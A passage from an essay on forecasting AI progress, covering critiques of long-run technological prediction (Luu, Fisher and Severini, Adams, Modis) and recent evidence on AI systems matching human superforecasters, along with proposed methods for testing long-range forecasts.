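Readers found faults in Luu's argument too. In the discussion of *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, Cotra's husband, who disclosed the relationship, pointed out that Luu had mistaken a nearly thousandfold change in computing for a sixfold one, and Luu corrected the error. Cotra's husband added that moving the model from 34% to 78% takes a change of about ten-millionfold, and that physics and past trends narrow the range. He thinks the amount of computing needed to train such an AI is much more uncertain. The discussion also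 includes an objection to Luu's strict reading of the volunteers' marks for Kurzweil. If each prediction for 2019 is given the mark that volunteers chose most often, 14 count as true, compared with 3 under Luu's reading.

Luu is right that a detailed model can't be more reliable than its least certain input, but that is no reason to expect AI later rather than sooner. Todd found that most of the recent forecasts underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve. Karnofsky's conclusion is also more modest than Luu's criticism suggests. A forecast can be too unreliable to plan a particular year around and still be good enough to show that a possibility deserves attention.

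### A critique of long-run prediction

Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that the dispute over AI is less about technology than about history and philosophy. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics". Strong transformationalists think this change is inevitable, while weak ones think it is only likely. Strong skeptics think nobody can usefully predict technology over the long term. Weak skeptics make such predictions but disagree with the transformationalists about the rate of growth or the right model.

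The idea of ever-faster progress is older than computers. The American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling and proposed a "Law of Acceleration". In 1909 he extended it to human thought, which he expected to shoot up in "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil similarly claims that technology as a whole keeps accelerating, with a new invention taking over as each old one levels off.

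Sceptics have also misjudged growth curves. Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil, believes that growth under competition always follows an S-shaped curve and flattens out. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has passed 90%. Some economists point instead to bottlenecks. By one estimate, the productivity of research halves about every 13 years, so each new advance takes more people and money.

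Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists carry a heavy burden of argument. They must show that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that history is regular enough to predict over long periods, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Strong transformationalists must be certain of all three.

This is a good objection to anyone who calls the outcome inevitable, but it is weaker against people who only think it likely. If three independent claims are each 80% likely, the chance that all three are true is 51%. At 50% each, it is 12.5%, still far more than 1 in 52. The list is also more demanding than it needs to be. An AI that did most jobs would transform society whether or not philosophers agreed that it was intelligent, and progress in AI would only need to continue for some years. One of the technical doubts cited, that AI trained on human work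 will not outperform humans, looks much weaker now that AI has solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

Their warning about competition is harder to dismiss. If companies and governments believe that AI will transform the world and that whoever builds it first will win, they will race to build it. Belief in the forecast could then help make it come true, just as heeding a warning can prevent what it predicts.

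### Could AI forecasters do better?

In October 2025, when human superforecasters still outperformed AI systems, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* described a disagreement about how long that lead would last. The statistician Nate Silver had said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen had said one or two. Cowen was much closer. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's test.

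The humans in that comparison made their forecasts in 2024, and the institute uses statistics to adjust for the time since then. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the institute also warns that its own method becomes less reliable with time. A contest on the website Metaculus avoids this problem by giving people and AI systems the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be due to luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points.

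Much of the AI systems' performance comes from extensive research. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, estimates that they can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. One system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question.

People are already asking AI forecasters about the distant future. For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander asked one how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. The company de Neufville works with has a forecast on whether the Nasdaq share index will fall at least 65% from its peak before the end of 2030. Nobody can score these answers yet, and skill on short-term questions may not carry over. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) likewise called human superforecasters an imperfect fit for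 long-term questions.

There are already signs that their skill has limits. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. AI solved one in September. Alexander also describes a test from about a year earlier in which AI systems did much worse on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Long-range questions involve many such conditions. They also depend heavily on politics and culture, and *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that even people with excellent records of forecasting AI's abilities have done badly on those subjects.

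Researchers could test long-range skill by using AI to record thousands of forecasts for 2030, 2035 and 2040 at little expense, then waiting for the results. The AI systems will be obsolete by then, so somebody would have to preserve them to learn anything about the method. The results would also provide less evidence than the same number of independent results, because many questions about 2040 depend on how far AI advances, and one wrong assumption about that could spoil hundreds of answers.

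Testing AI forecasters on the past would be quicker than waiting for new forecasts to resolve. Researchers in 2026 could ask a model to forecast 1990 from what people knew in 1960. But an ordinary model's training data includes what happened, so they would have to train one only on text from before 1960. With so much less training data, that model would probably forecast worse than the systems people want to test.

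A third possibility is to use an artificial world. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to test conditional and causal forecasts. Researchers can replay the same game many times to see how often each outcome occurs, or change one decision and measure its effect. They could also test long-range forecasts by asking about events hundreds of turns ahead and getting the answers within hours. However, players can read the game's full list of inventions at the start, whereas Kaempffert had no way to look up future inventions such as the home computer when he wrote about the year 2000.
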